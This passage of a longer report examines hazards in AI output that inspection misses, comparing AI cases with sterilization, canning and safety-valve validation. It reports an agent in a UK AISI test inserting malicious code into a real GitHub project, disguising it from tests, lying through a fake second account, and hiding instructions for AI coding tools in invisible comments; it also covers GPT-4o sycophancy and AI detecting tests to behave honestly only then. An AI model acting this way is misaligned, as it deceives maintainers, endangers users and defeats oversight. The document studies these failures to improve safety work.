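In the experiments, researchers knew which patches were vulnerable and which books had a sponsor. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of the hazardous outputs, so a hazard that readers of the output miss is discovered only if something else reveals it. In the known cases, this has ranged from a half-second delay at login to an email from the people responsible.

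### A backdoor in a compression library

The xz backdoor of 2024 shows how readers can miss a dangerous change even when the source code is public, although as far as anyone knows, people made it without AI. Many Linux systems include xz, a package of compression tools. Somebody used it to plant code that interfered with ssh, the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely, which probably gave an attacker a way in.

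Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how he found the backdoor. Over several weeks he had noticed that ssh logins on a development version of the Debian operating system used a lot of processor time, and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new xz installed and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive and looked for where the two runs diverged.

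Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it appeared only in the release archives that Linux distributors download, not in the project's repository. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) therefore said that looking at the repository revealed nothing wrong. A reviewer could have found the extra line by comparing an archive with the repository, or looked up the two files and noticed that no test in the first affected version used them. The defect was present in the output, but someone reading the source code had little reason to look where it was.

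Testers could also easily have missed the xz backdoor. It installed itself only when someone built xz as a package for certain Linux systems, and it stayed inactive when it detected some debugging tools. The valgrind errors attracted attention, but the person making the changes discussed "fixes" for them on mailing lists, and the next version included attempted workarounds.

The first affected version came out in late February 2024, and Freund published his findings on 29 March. By then only a few distributions had adopted either affected version, mostly in pre-release systems.

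### Published vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that researchers can trace to AI-written code. It listed 78 for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical. One, similar to the overflow in the image library, was in code that the AI agent Devin helped write for PDFME, a library for PDF files. The code would unpack a small compressed file until the computer ran out of memory. Another vulnerability, in the program MyTube, let people become administrators without logging in.

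Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the researchers attribute a vulnerability to an AI tool:

1. They start from a published security advisory and find the change that fixed the problem.
2. They use a command called "git blame", which shows who last changed each line of a program and when, to trace the fix back to the change that introduced the vulnerability.
3. They check that earlier change for signs of an AI tool, such as a note naming the tool as co-author.
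4. A language model analyses the vulnerability and then judges whether the earlier change caused it.

Cases can drop out at every step. The researchers had a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories they scanned, so they could not trace the other 35,600 or so. Tracing is also harder when the fix only adds a missing check, such as a lower limit on an amount, because there may be no faulty line to trace. A developer who copies code from a chat window leaves no sign that an AI tool wrote it.

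Developers can also delete the signs that AI wrote their code. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) quotes Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, who called an earlier total of 74 a lower bound. He cited OpenClaw, a project that appears to consist largely of AI-written code and has more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because most traces of AI had disappeared. If AI wrote all the faulty code in OpenClaw, that is about one case in 15.

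The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI-generated code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). Developers may have been publishing more AI-written code, but the count would also rise if more people searched for flaws or more tools labeled the code they generated. The figures are grouped by disclosure date, so they don't show how long each flaw had gone unnoticed.

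These counts also don't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. That comparison would require knowing what share of published code AI wrote, and the researchers can't assume that people wrote the code behind the remaining advisories.

### Malicious code that a maintainer refused

In July 2026, people caught a malicious change to a real open-source project before it reached users. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert the malicious code during a test. Agents in the test had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse.

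The project was myNetwork, a network-scanning program whose code is on GitHub. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent submitted what looked like an ordinary bug fix. One version of the hidden code downloaded another script after installation while making the installation appear successful. The agent also tried to keep malicious code from running during the project's automatic tests, so passing them would have been little evidence that the code was safe.

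AISI says a human maintainer caught the code and refused it. A Reuters report, published by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, adds that an outsider had warned the maintainer. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, wrote on the project's page that the change contained hidden malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to say the change was clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He held to his warning after consulting Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and the maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear how much the warning influenced the refusal.

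Demir also ran the code in an isolated environment. Gooding says he did this before he posted the warning, whereas SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) says it settled his doubts after the agent's replies. The case is only partly a success for inspection, because reading the code and the messages around it was enough to make Demir suspicious, but he also relied on running the code.

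The agent had set a separate trap for AI reviewers. In a bug report for another project by the same developer, it hid instructions telling AI coding tools to download and run a script. It put them in a type of comment that GitHub doesn't display but that AI tools receive when they read the underlying text, so a person looking at the page would have seen an ordinary bug report. Demir found these instructions too.

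The whole run lasted 34.5 hours. The public warning came during that time, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes. AISI discovered what was happening another way, when its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour, but nobody had been monitoring the agent's actions in real time. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

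Gooding contrasts this with an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, without needing a maintainer's approval. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

### An update that looked good in tests

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed many checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model pleased users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. This behaviour, known as sycophancy, can be hard to recognize in a single reply, because the same encouragement to leave a job may be good advice for one person and harmful to another.

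Before release, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions and checked it for safety, mainly against malicious users. Staff experts talked to it at length, and a small number of ordinary users compared it with the existing version. The model did well on the test questions overall, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

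The user test was poorly suited to finding this hazard, since people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' preference for agreeable answers may therefore have both helped cause the problem and made the test results look good. If so, the test added little as a check on the training.

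OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the sycophantic version could reach many people within days. The behaviour was strong enough for people to notice, and a milder change in the same direction could have lasted much longer.

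### AI comments under false identities

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite arguments against it (Willison, 2025). They posted more than 1,700 comments in the forum, which has over 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, so it came to light without anyone having to detect it.

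Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posting the AI-generated comments posed as people including a rape victim, a counsellor specializing in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. Forum members thought real people had written the comments. According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* (2025), the moderators found out when the researchers emailed them. The moderators told the forum in late April 2025, five to six months after the experiment began.

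Forum members couldn't tell from a comment whether its author existed, since a real survivor of rape could have written the same words. The researchers knew the identities were false and approved the comments anyway. They had checked the comments for harmful content, but the moderators objected to the deception itself and to the manipulation of people who had not agreed to take part.

The university and the forum disagreed about what counted as a loss. In a reply that the moderators quoted, the university called risks such as trauma minimal, although it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. For the forum, the possible losses included its members' trust that they were arguing with people. A reviewer using the university's list of losses could approve a comment that a reviewer using the forum's list would have to reject.

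### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Case reports show that such hazards occur outside the laboratory and how people found them. They can't show how common the hazards are, because undiscovered hazards are never reported. Freund found the xz backdoor because its slow search through the computer's memory caused a delay, and he might not have noticed a faster search. If the Zurich researchers had not disclosed what they had done, forum members might still believe that they had been talking to real people.

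This selection also makes subtle hazards look rarer than they are. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 dangerous outputs, half of them conspicuous and half subtle, and people discover 50% of the conspicuous ones and 2% of the subtle ones. The published record will contain 250 conspicuous cases and 10 subtle ones, so subtle hazards will seem to make up about 4% of the total instead of half.

Reported delays are also misleading because they cover only problems that someone has found. It took about a month to discover the xz backdoor and three days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o, but a vulnerability that has gone unnoticed for ten years is not yet included in any average.

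Measuring a rate requires examining a whole set of outputs, including those that raised no suspicion. After the alert, AISI used automated searches and expert analysis to review all 122 runs of its test, and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. That is the rate for this test if the review missed nothing, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

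Researchers can also replay a known case to measure how often a model misbehaves in it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted the agent's run many times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These percentages apply to one starting point in a run that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often an agent would reach such a point. AISI is also searching the records of its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

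## How other industries handle defects that final inspection misses

A finished weld can look perfect and still be brittle inside. X-rays reveal some faults, but the surest way to learn how much load a weld will carry is to break it, which destroys the product. Manufacturers therefore make sample welds with a particular metal, current and speed, break them to test their strength, and use the same metal and settings for the welds they deliver. This is an example of process validation, which means showing in advance that a process reliably gives good products when the products can't be fully checked afterwards.

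Sterile drugs, canned food, and emergency equipment that sits idle until needed can also have dangers that nobody can see in the finished product. For decades, engineers in these industries have identified these dangers and set limits on something they can measure instead.

### Rules for processes that nobody can check afterwards

Clause 8.5.1(f) of ISO 9001, the general standard *Quality management systems* (2015), requires organizations to validate and periodically revalidate processes "where the resulting output cannot be verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement". Nichols (2025) notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that people in the trade call these "special processes".

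ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. It keeps the validation requirement, according to Advisera's *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, and contains no specific requirement on AI, according to DQS's *ISO 9001 Revision 2026*. AI output therefore falls under the general rule. On a plain reading, a certified company that sells AI-made analyses would have to validate how it produces them if it can't verify the finished analyses.

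The equivalent rule for medical devices, clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485 (*Validation of processes for production and service provision*), covers output that "cannot be or is not verified" later and whose defects therefore appear only in use. The words "is not" extend the rule to output that could be verified but isn't. Nobody can verify the wage analysis from the report alone, so it falls under "cannot". The overflow in the image library falls under "is not" if the team could have found it with a fuzzer but never ran one.

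The clause also says a manufacturer's procedures must include criteria for approving the process, qualified equipment and staff, a reason for the size of any statistical sample, and rules for approving changes and repeating the validation. Manufacturers must validate software used in production before its first use and, where appropriate, after any change.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) earlier rule for medical devices required manufacturers to validate a process if later inspection and testing could not "fully" verify its results, as quoted by Oriel STAT A MATRIX. Not every process needed validation, and an FDA guide to the rule told inspectors to find out first whether later inspection and testing could fully verify the results.

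Since 2 February 2026, American device makers have had to follow ISO 13485 instead. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar overall, but the agency can now also read companies' internal audits and their audits of suppliers, which the old rule exempted. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a device counts as "adulterated" if its maker breaks any applicable requirement. An inspector can therefore establish that a device is adulterated by showing that its maker didn't validate a process that needed it, even without finding a fault in the device.

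### Why testing twenty vials proves little

Suppose 1% of the vials in a large batch of an injectable drug contain live bacteria, and a laboratory tests 20 vials from the batch. Even if the test never misses contamination, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the batch would probably pass.

Testing a larger sample helps, but not enough to catch rare contamination. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated, the laboratory would need to test 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one contaminated vial. If the manufacturer wants no more than one contaminated vial in a million, reliably catching a batch at that limit would take about three million vials, and testing a vial uses it up. A clean result from 20 vials is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with contamination in almost 14% of the batch.

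The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) sets standards for medicines. Its *Sterility Tests* states that a satisfactory result shows only that the laboratory found no contaminating microorganism in the sample under the test conditions. Assurance about the batch comes mainly from validating the sterilization process. USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* defines a batch's sterility in terms of probability, requiring the chance of a contaminated unit to be acceptably remote. FDA takes a similar view of drugs in general. In a 2008 draft of its guidance, it wrote that manufacturers have to build quality into a product because inspection and testing cannot adequately assure it.

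Steam sterilization shows how a process can support a claim that no test of the product could. At a fixed temperature, heat kills a roughly constant share of the surviving bacteria each minute. Suppose each vial starts with 100 spores, the tough dormant form of some bacteria, and that every minute at 121 °C kills 90% of those still alive. The average number of survivors per vial after t minutes is:

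N = 100 × 10⁻ᵗ

After two minutes, one spore per vial survives on average. After eight minutes, about one vial in a million still contains a live spore. That rate is too low to observe directly, but a laboratory can count survivors after one, two and three minutes and extrapolate.

The line describes spores in a laboratory, so manufacturers also have to check the real sterilizer. They place strips carrying about a million especially heat-resistant spores in the parts of the load that warm up most slowly. If nothing grows from the strips afterwards, the spores on the product should also be dead, because they are fewer and less resistant to heat.

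Some drugs cannot survive heat sterilization, so manufacturers sterilize the ingredients and containers separately and fill the vials in a sterile room. To validate the process, they run the filling line with a nutrient broth in place of the drug and check whether anything grows. If 5,000 containers of broth stay clear, the contamination rate is probably below 0.06%. That is much stronger evidence than 20 clean vials, but it is far from enough to show a rate as low as one in a million.

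### Canned food and botulinum toxin

The bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* makes one of the most poisonous substances known. Its spores survive boiling, and it grows without oxygen, including inside a sealed can. A can of beans that contains the toxin may look, smell and taste normal.

Canneries use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) to prevent defects that final inspection would miss. The food company Pillsbury developed the method in the 1960s, working with NASA and the US Army on food for astronauts. Testing the finished food thoroughly enough would have used up a large part of each batch. Under HACCP, a company identifies what could make its food dangerous and the steps where it can prevent this. It then sets a measurable limit for each step, monitors the step, keeps records, and decides in advance what to do if a batch breaks the limit.

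For botulinum toxin, the usual limits are:

| What the company measures | Typical limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity | pH of 4.6 or lower | The bacterium cannot grow in food this acidic. |
| Time and temperature, for less acidic canned food | About 3 minutes at 121 °C in the coldest part of the can | The heat kills the spores. |
| Storage temperature, for some vacuum-packed chilled food | About 3 °C or lower | The bacterium cannot grow in such cold. |

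Food scientists chose the three minutes so that a single spore would have roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving. At 111 °C, the same effect takes about 30 minutes. If the recorder shows that a batch spent only three minutes at 111 °C, the cannery has to heat it again, have a specialist assess it or destroy it, even if nobody has found toxin in any can. Most of those cans may be safe to eat, but the cannery accepts the waste because it can't tell which ones are.

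HACCP calls the harmful substance or organism the "hazard", while STPA would use the word for a state of the system, such as the cannery releasing food in which the toxin can form. Under either definition, the company enforces the limit by measuring temperature and time.

The method depends on people keeping to the limits. In 2007, several Americans developed botulism after eating canned chili sauce from a Georgia plant that had heated some of its cans less than the limit required, although the limit itself was correct.

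### Equipment that fails without anyone noticing

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years because it has to close only if the pressure gets too high. If it jams open, the plant runs as before. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, calls this a "dangerous undetected" failure. It is dangerous because the valve can no longer close when needed, and undetected because the automatic self-checks don't reveal it. A valve that closes for no reason stops production, but that is a safe failure.

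Engineers look for dangerous undetected failures with proof tests, in which they make the valve close on purpose at regular intervals. Between tests, they can't know whether it still works, but they can calculate how likely it is to fail when needed. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and T the number of hours between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. After t hours it is about λt, provided that this number is small. It therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to λT, and its average is half the final value:

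average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

Suppose the valve has one such failure per million hours and engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. If the pressure rises at a random moment, the probability that the valve fails to close is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044 (1 in 228). That is within the range for the second of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, which runs from 0.001 to 0.01. Monthly tests would reduce the probability to about 0.0004, within the range for the stricter third level.

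The formula assumes that the proof test finds every failure. Suppose it finds only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after ten years. The average then becomes 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044, or about 0.0083, almost twice as high. The failures that the test can't find are a tenth of the total, but they account for about half of the risk because they last much longer.

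### What these methods need in order to work for AI

These methods rest on a known mechanism, a stable process and a measurable proxy, which is something people can measure in place of the danger itself. Heat kills spores at a known rate, today's sterilizer works like yesterday's, and a thermometer shows whether the load got hot enough. The three kinds of AI output meet these conditions to different degrees:

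| | Known mechanism | Stable process | Measurable proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental vulnerabilities | For some kinds, such as memory errors | Only while the model, tools and tasks stay similar | Partly, through rule checks and planted flaws |
| Selected analyses | Yes | Yes, if the analyst has to follow a fixed plan | The number of analyses run, if the log is complete |
| Steering | Only in part | Rarely, since sponsors and instructions change | The sponsor's effect on choices, if the sponsor is known |

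Programmers know how memory errors like the overflow in the image library arise, so a team can remove one of the conditions for them by using a programming language that checks every write. Acidity similarly stops *Clostridium botulinum* from growing. No comparable measure prevents every missing check like the one in the holiday program, because each program needs its own rules.

Process stability is a bigger problem. In the tests on SusVibes tasks, the share of the best agent's working patches that were also secure roughly doubled in the nine months to September 2026, so a validation of the earlier agent would be weak evidence about the later one. A provider can also change a model while keeping its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The tasks vary too. A sterilizer may process the same vials every day, while a coding agent may write a login page in the morning and an image parser in the afternoon.

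A team can measure its review process by planting known vulnerabilities, much as manufacturers test sterilization with spore strips. But manufacturers choose spores that are harder to kill than the ones on the product, while planted vulnerabilities usually resemble flaws already found, so they may be easier to catch than real ones. Passing functional tests is even weaker evidence that code is secure, since most of the working patches in the SusVibes tests were vulnerable.

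The formula for hidden failures applies to parts that wear out or break at random, which software doesn't do. The overflow was in the library from the first day, so the chance that the library contains it doesn't grow with time. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 treat design faults, including software faults, separately from random hardware failures and control them mainly through prescribed development methods.

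By contrast, a program that keeps receiving AI-written changes does gain new vulnerabilities over time. If two a year get past review and a yearly audit finds and removes them all, the program contains an average of one at any given time. Quarterly audits would reduce this to 0.25. If each quarterly audit found only half of the vulnerabilities present, the average would be 0.75, and any kind of flaw that the audits always miss would keep accumulating.

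These methods suit selected analyses better than they suit vulnerabilities, even though a reader is less likely to recognize a selected analysis. Choosing the best of many results raises the rate of false findings as a matter of probability, and the number of analyses run is easy to count when the log is complete. A department could set a rule, such as requiring one registered analysis or a report of all 32, and reject any report that breaks it without having to show that the conclusion is wrong.

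It could also validate the system the way drug makers test a filling line with broth. Someone shuffles the wages among the participants 100 times, so that any apparent benefit from the training scheme is due to luck, and has the system analyse each shuffled dataset. A system that runs one fixed analysis with a 5% false-positive rate should report a benefit about five times. If the system reports one 30 times, it is probably selecting its results, even if every report looks sound. Miao and colleagues' test on shuffled immigration figures worked on the same principle.

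Nobody has the equivalent of a temperature chart for steering. Given Akbulut and colleagues' results, a limit on manipulative techniques would not reliably limit the effect. Counting shoppers' choices is a better proxy when the auditor knows who the sponsor is, but the result applies only to the instructions, products and shoppers tested. An operator who later changes the instructions has a new, unvalidated process.

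### When the process responds to the test

Spores and valves behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so methods designed for them can fail when a person or system adapts to the test.

Food makers met this problem in 2008, when suppliers in China watered down milk and hid this by adding melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. Buyers estimated the protein in milk from its nitrogen, which had been a reasonable proxy until suppliers had a reason to raise nitrogen without raising protein. The diluted milk passed the test, and hundreds of thousands of children fell ill.

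Developers can cause something similar in an AI system, even if no one intends to cheat, by training it on the measure they later use to test it. OpenAI did much the same with users' approval of GPT-4o. A security test also becomes less informative when agents pass it because they remember the published fix.

A system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the exhaust controls fully on. American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The agent in AISI's test and whoever planted the xz backdoor also tried to keep their code inactive during testing or debugging.

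Test results become much less reliable when an AI can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose an assistant steers shoppers in 10% of ordinary conversations, and testers can tell when it does. If it treats tests like any other conversation, the chance of 100 clean tests in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If it recognizes 95% of the tests and answers those honestly, it steers in only 0.5% of tests, and the chance of 100 clean ones is about 61%. More tests would eventually expose the steering, but the measured rate would be 20 times too low. If the assistant recognized every test, no number of tests would expose it.

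Researchers exposed the difference in Volkswagen's cars by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The closest equivalent for AI is to check a random sample of real work after it is finished. A team could have specialists examine patches it has already accepted, and an operator could compare real purchases with and without the sponsorship. These checks avoid an artificial test that a system might recognize, but an agent that expects them could still try to hide what it does.

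Some controls work regardless of how the system behaves. Acidity stops the bacterium from growing even if nobody measures it, and an environment that checks every write to memory stops the overflow whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate. For the vacuum cleaner recommendation, the operator could withhold the sponsor's identity from the part of the system that chooses the products. Changing the sponsor could then no longer change the choice, but any brand preference the model acquired in training would remain, and finding that preference would require evidence about the model itself.

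## Writing the hazard at the system boundary

A cannery can enforce its limits on time and temperature because a recorder shows when a batch has broken them. Anyone who writes a hazard for AI output has to decide what to describe, and there are at least five candidates:

| What the hazard describes | Patch | Analysis | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognizable output | The AI system delivers code that multiplies picture dimensions in 32-bit arithmetic without an overflow check. | The AI system delivers a report that doesn't say how many analyses it ran. | The assistant compares two products without giving both prices. |
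| A fact | A released version of the library contains a memory error that untrusted input can reach. | The department holds a result that the AI system picked after comparing several. | The assistant's recommendation depends on who pays the operator. |
| A rate | More than one accepted patch in 1,000 contains such an error. | The AI system reports a benefit in more than 10% of datasets that contain none. | Payment raises a product's share of purchases by more than two percentage points. |
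| Unchecked reliance | The team releases a patch without an independent test for memory errors. | The department acts on an analysis that nobody independent has repeated with other reasonable choices. | The operator puts an assistant into service without comparing its advice with and without the sponsor. |
| A downstream state | A program that uses the library writes outside its reserved memory. | The department pays for a training scheme that doesn't raise wages. | A shopper pays for a vacuum cleaner without having seen that a rival costs half as much and cleans better. |

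Each entry would also need a link to a loss, such as stolen data, wasted public money or a worse purchase, to fit the STPA handbook's formula. Some of these wordings belong elsewhere in the analysis under the handbook's three criteria. It also matters whether anyone can establish that the state has occurred, and do so in time to act.

### Something recognizable in the output

A recognizable state is the easiest to test and enforce. Amer and colleagues point out that if a rule concerns only the form of a text, such as a ban on certain phrases, a simple program can always decide whether a text breaks it, taking one step per character. A guard could apply all three entries in the first row of the table before anyone used the output. For agents, Amer and colleagues prefer a monitor that stops named actions at the system's boundary to a guard that judges the agent's requests beforehand.

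*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives rules of this kind using STPA. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent emails colleagues to move the meeting and mentions the appointment. A language model that screens outgoing emails might let this one through if it didn't infer from the appointment's title that the appointment was sensitive.

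Doshi and colleagues propose attaching a privacy label to every event instead. Anything the agent derives from a private event inherits the label, and software outside the agent blocks any email that would send labelled data to the wrong person. Nobody has to recognize a sensitive sentence, because the rule depends on where the data came from.

Doshi and colleagues tried the idea on a formal model of the agent, using a tool that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the tool quickly found runs in which private data leaked. With the rules, it found none, and the modelled agent could still reschedule meetings. This early evidence comes from a model rather than a working agent, and any guarantee depends on correct labels. They also limit the method to agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.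 A similar label could keep the sponsor's identity away from the part of the shopping assistant that chooses products, but an arithmetic error can't be labelled until someone notices it.

One objection is that a sign of danger can be absent when the danger is present. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar mismatch in the landing of a Tupolev aircraft in Moscow in 2012. Its software let the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, deploy only if switches registered weight on the wheels. The landing was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches didn't activate even though the aircraft was on the ground. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

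The signs in the table can make a hazardous output look safe or a harmless one look hazardous. A report can state a false number of analyses, and an assistant can give both prices but omit that the rival cleans better. Conversely, 32-bit multiplication is harmless if the library has already rejected large pictures. That code causes no loss in any environment, so it does not meet the handbook's second criterion.

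A coding pattern is also like a hydraulic leak, which the handbook treats as a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others, and they suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. A list of coding patterns would be far longer, since *AutoSUIT Bench* alone covers 232 types of weakness. Such patterns are more useful as safety constraints, which a guard can enforce without anyone claiming they cover the whole danger. Even then, blocking has drawbacks, as in Amer and colleagues' example of a security tool that excludes an unfamiliar approach needed to recognize a vulnerability.

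### A fact that nobody may have seen

One of the handbook's hazards is "Aircraft airframe integrity is lost". A crack inside a wing can make this true before any inspector sees it, and the three criteria don't require anyone to notice.

The handbook has a similar rule for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas require the context to be the actual state of affairs, not what the controller believes. An analyst should therefore write "the automatic brake operates during a normal takeoff" rather than "the automatic brake operates when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", because the mistaken belief is only one possible cause. By the same rule, the analyst should write "the reviewer approves a patch that contains a memory error", whether or not the reviewer could have known about the error.

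All three factual entries meet the criteria. The memory error leads to a loss if an attacker sends the right picture. The selected result leads to a loss if the department expands a scheme that doesn't work, and the paid recommendation does if the sponsor's product is worse.

The difficulty is then to get feedback about the state. In STPA, a controller acts on a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which feedback can leave those beliefs wrong, and all of them can happen with AI output:

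- The controller receives incorrect feedback. A report says that the AI system ran one analysis when it ran 32.
- The controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. A team takes passed functional tests as a sign that the code is secure.
- The feedback arrives late or never. A researcher reports the overflow a year after the release.
- The necessary feedback doesn't exist. Nobody has run the assistant without the sponsor, so there is nothing to compare its advice with.

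To find out what feedback a design needs, Leveson and Thomas work backward from each controller's responsibilities. An aircraft's brake unit has to stop the wheels from skidding, so it must know when they skid, so it needs their speeds. The same steps work for the three AI outputs:

| Responsibility | What the person must know | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| The team holds back or withdraws a faulty library. | Whether any picture makes it write outside its memory | Fuzzing results, and crash reports from programs that check every write |
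| The department rejects a selected result. | Which other analyses the AI system ran | A complete log that the user can't edit |
| The operator removes the sponsor's influence. | Whether payment changes the advice | Many runs with and without the sponsor |

A hazard can be worth defining even if nobody can sense it. A controller can't correct a state it doesn't know about, but people can often prevent a state without sensing it. The handbook's constraint for the airframe is that its integrity "must be maintained under worst-case conditions", and designers can meet this by making the structure strong enough. Leveson and Thomas count design as a form of control, along with procedures, regulation and insurance. A programming language that checks every write protects the library by design, as extra strength protects the wing. Feedback is still necessary for anything the design doesn't rule out.

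Investigators also know from the factual wording what to look for. After an attack, they can establish that the library contained the error, even if too late for the first victims. With a complete log, the department can learn, before it spends any money, that the AI system selected its result. The recommendation is the hardest of the three cases, since most shoppers would have bought their vacuum cleaners before anyone had compared enough runs.

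### A tolerated rate

Amer and colleagues argue that if X depends on meaning or effect, nobody can exactly meet a requirement never to output X by inspecting outputs. They advise policymakers to state instead which errors a policy tolerates, how often, under what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong. This is a recommendation, not a consequence of their theorem, which leaves the choice of errors to the people who write the policy.

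Railway engineers already work this way. In the level-crossing example from CENELEC's 2001 report, the rate for an undetected failure of the light signals is 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 16 years at a single crossing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) set stricter design targets for functions whose failure could directly cause deaths. If a failure would typically kill several people, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, or about one in 114,000 years. If it would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

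The rate in these documents supplements a description of a hazard. A rate works best as a limit attached to a factual hazard. No particular library can be in the state "more than one accepted patch in 1,000", and nobody can count faulty patches without first defining what makes a patch faulty.

A more serious objection comes from railway practice, where CENELEC reported that its members agreed it is not feasible to quantify how free a system is from systematic faults, such as design mistakes. The 2015 regulation defines a systematic failure as one that "occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs". The overflow fits this definition because the same oversized picture triggers it every time. The regulation requires suppliers to control systematic faults through safety and quality processes, in addition to meeting the numerical target.

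Leveson and Thomas reject failure probabilities for software and people because these don't fail at random. In one of their accident examples, the maker of an aircraft battery had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Their handbook uses the case to show how parts of a system interact, since the battery fault also cut power to the equipment meant to clear the smoke. The case is also a reason for caution about calculated rates.

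This objection is stronger against a failure rate for the library than against a rate of faulty patches. Any one patch either contains the overflow or doesn't, but an AI system writes many patches, so a team can estimate what share of them are faulty. The estimate holds for future patches only while the model and the tasks stay similar. CENELEC similarly required railway suppliers to repeat their design analysis for every new architecture.

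Estimating the share takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted patch in 1,000 contains a reachable memory error, a team would have to examine 2,995 randomly chosen patches and find no errors. If it detects only half of the errors, it would need 5,990 patches. Testing the recommendation would take about 6,500 shoppers with the sponsor and as many without to reliably detect a rise of two percentage points, if 20% would choose the sponsored product anyway. The analysis takes less work to test, since a few hundred shuffled datasets are enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from one above 10%. None of these tests shows whether a particular patch, report or answer is bad.

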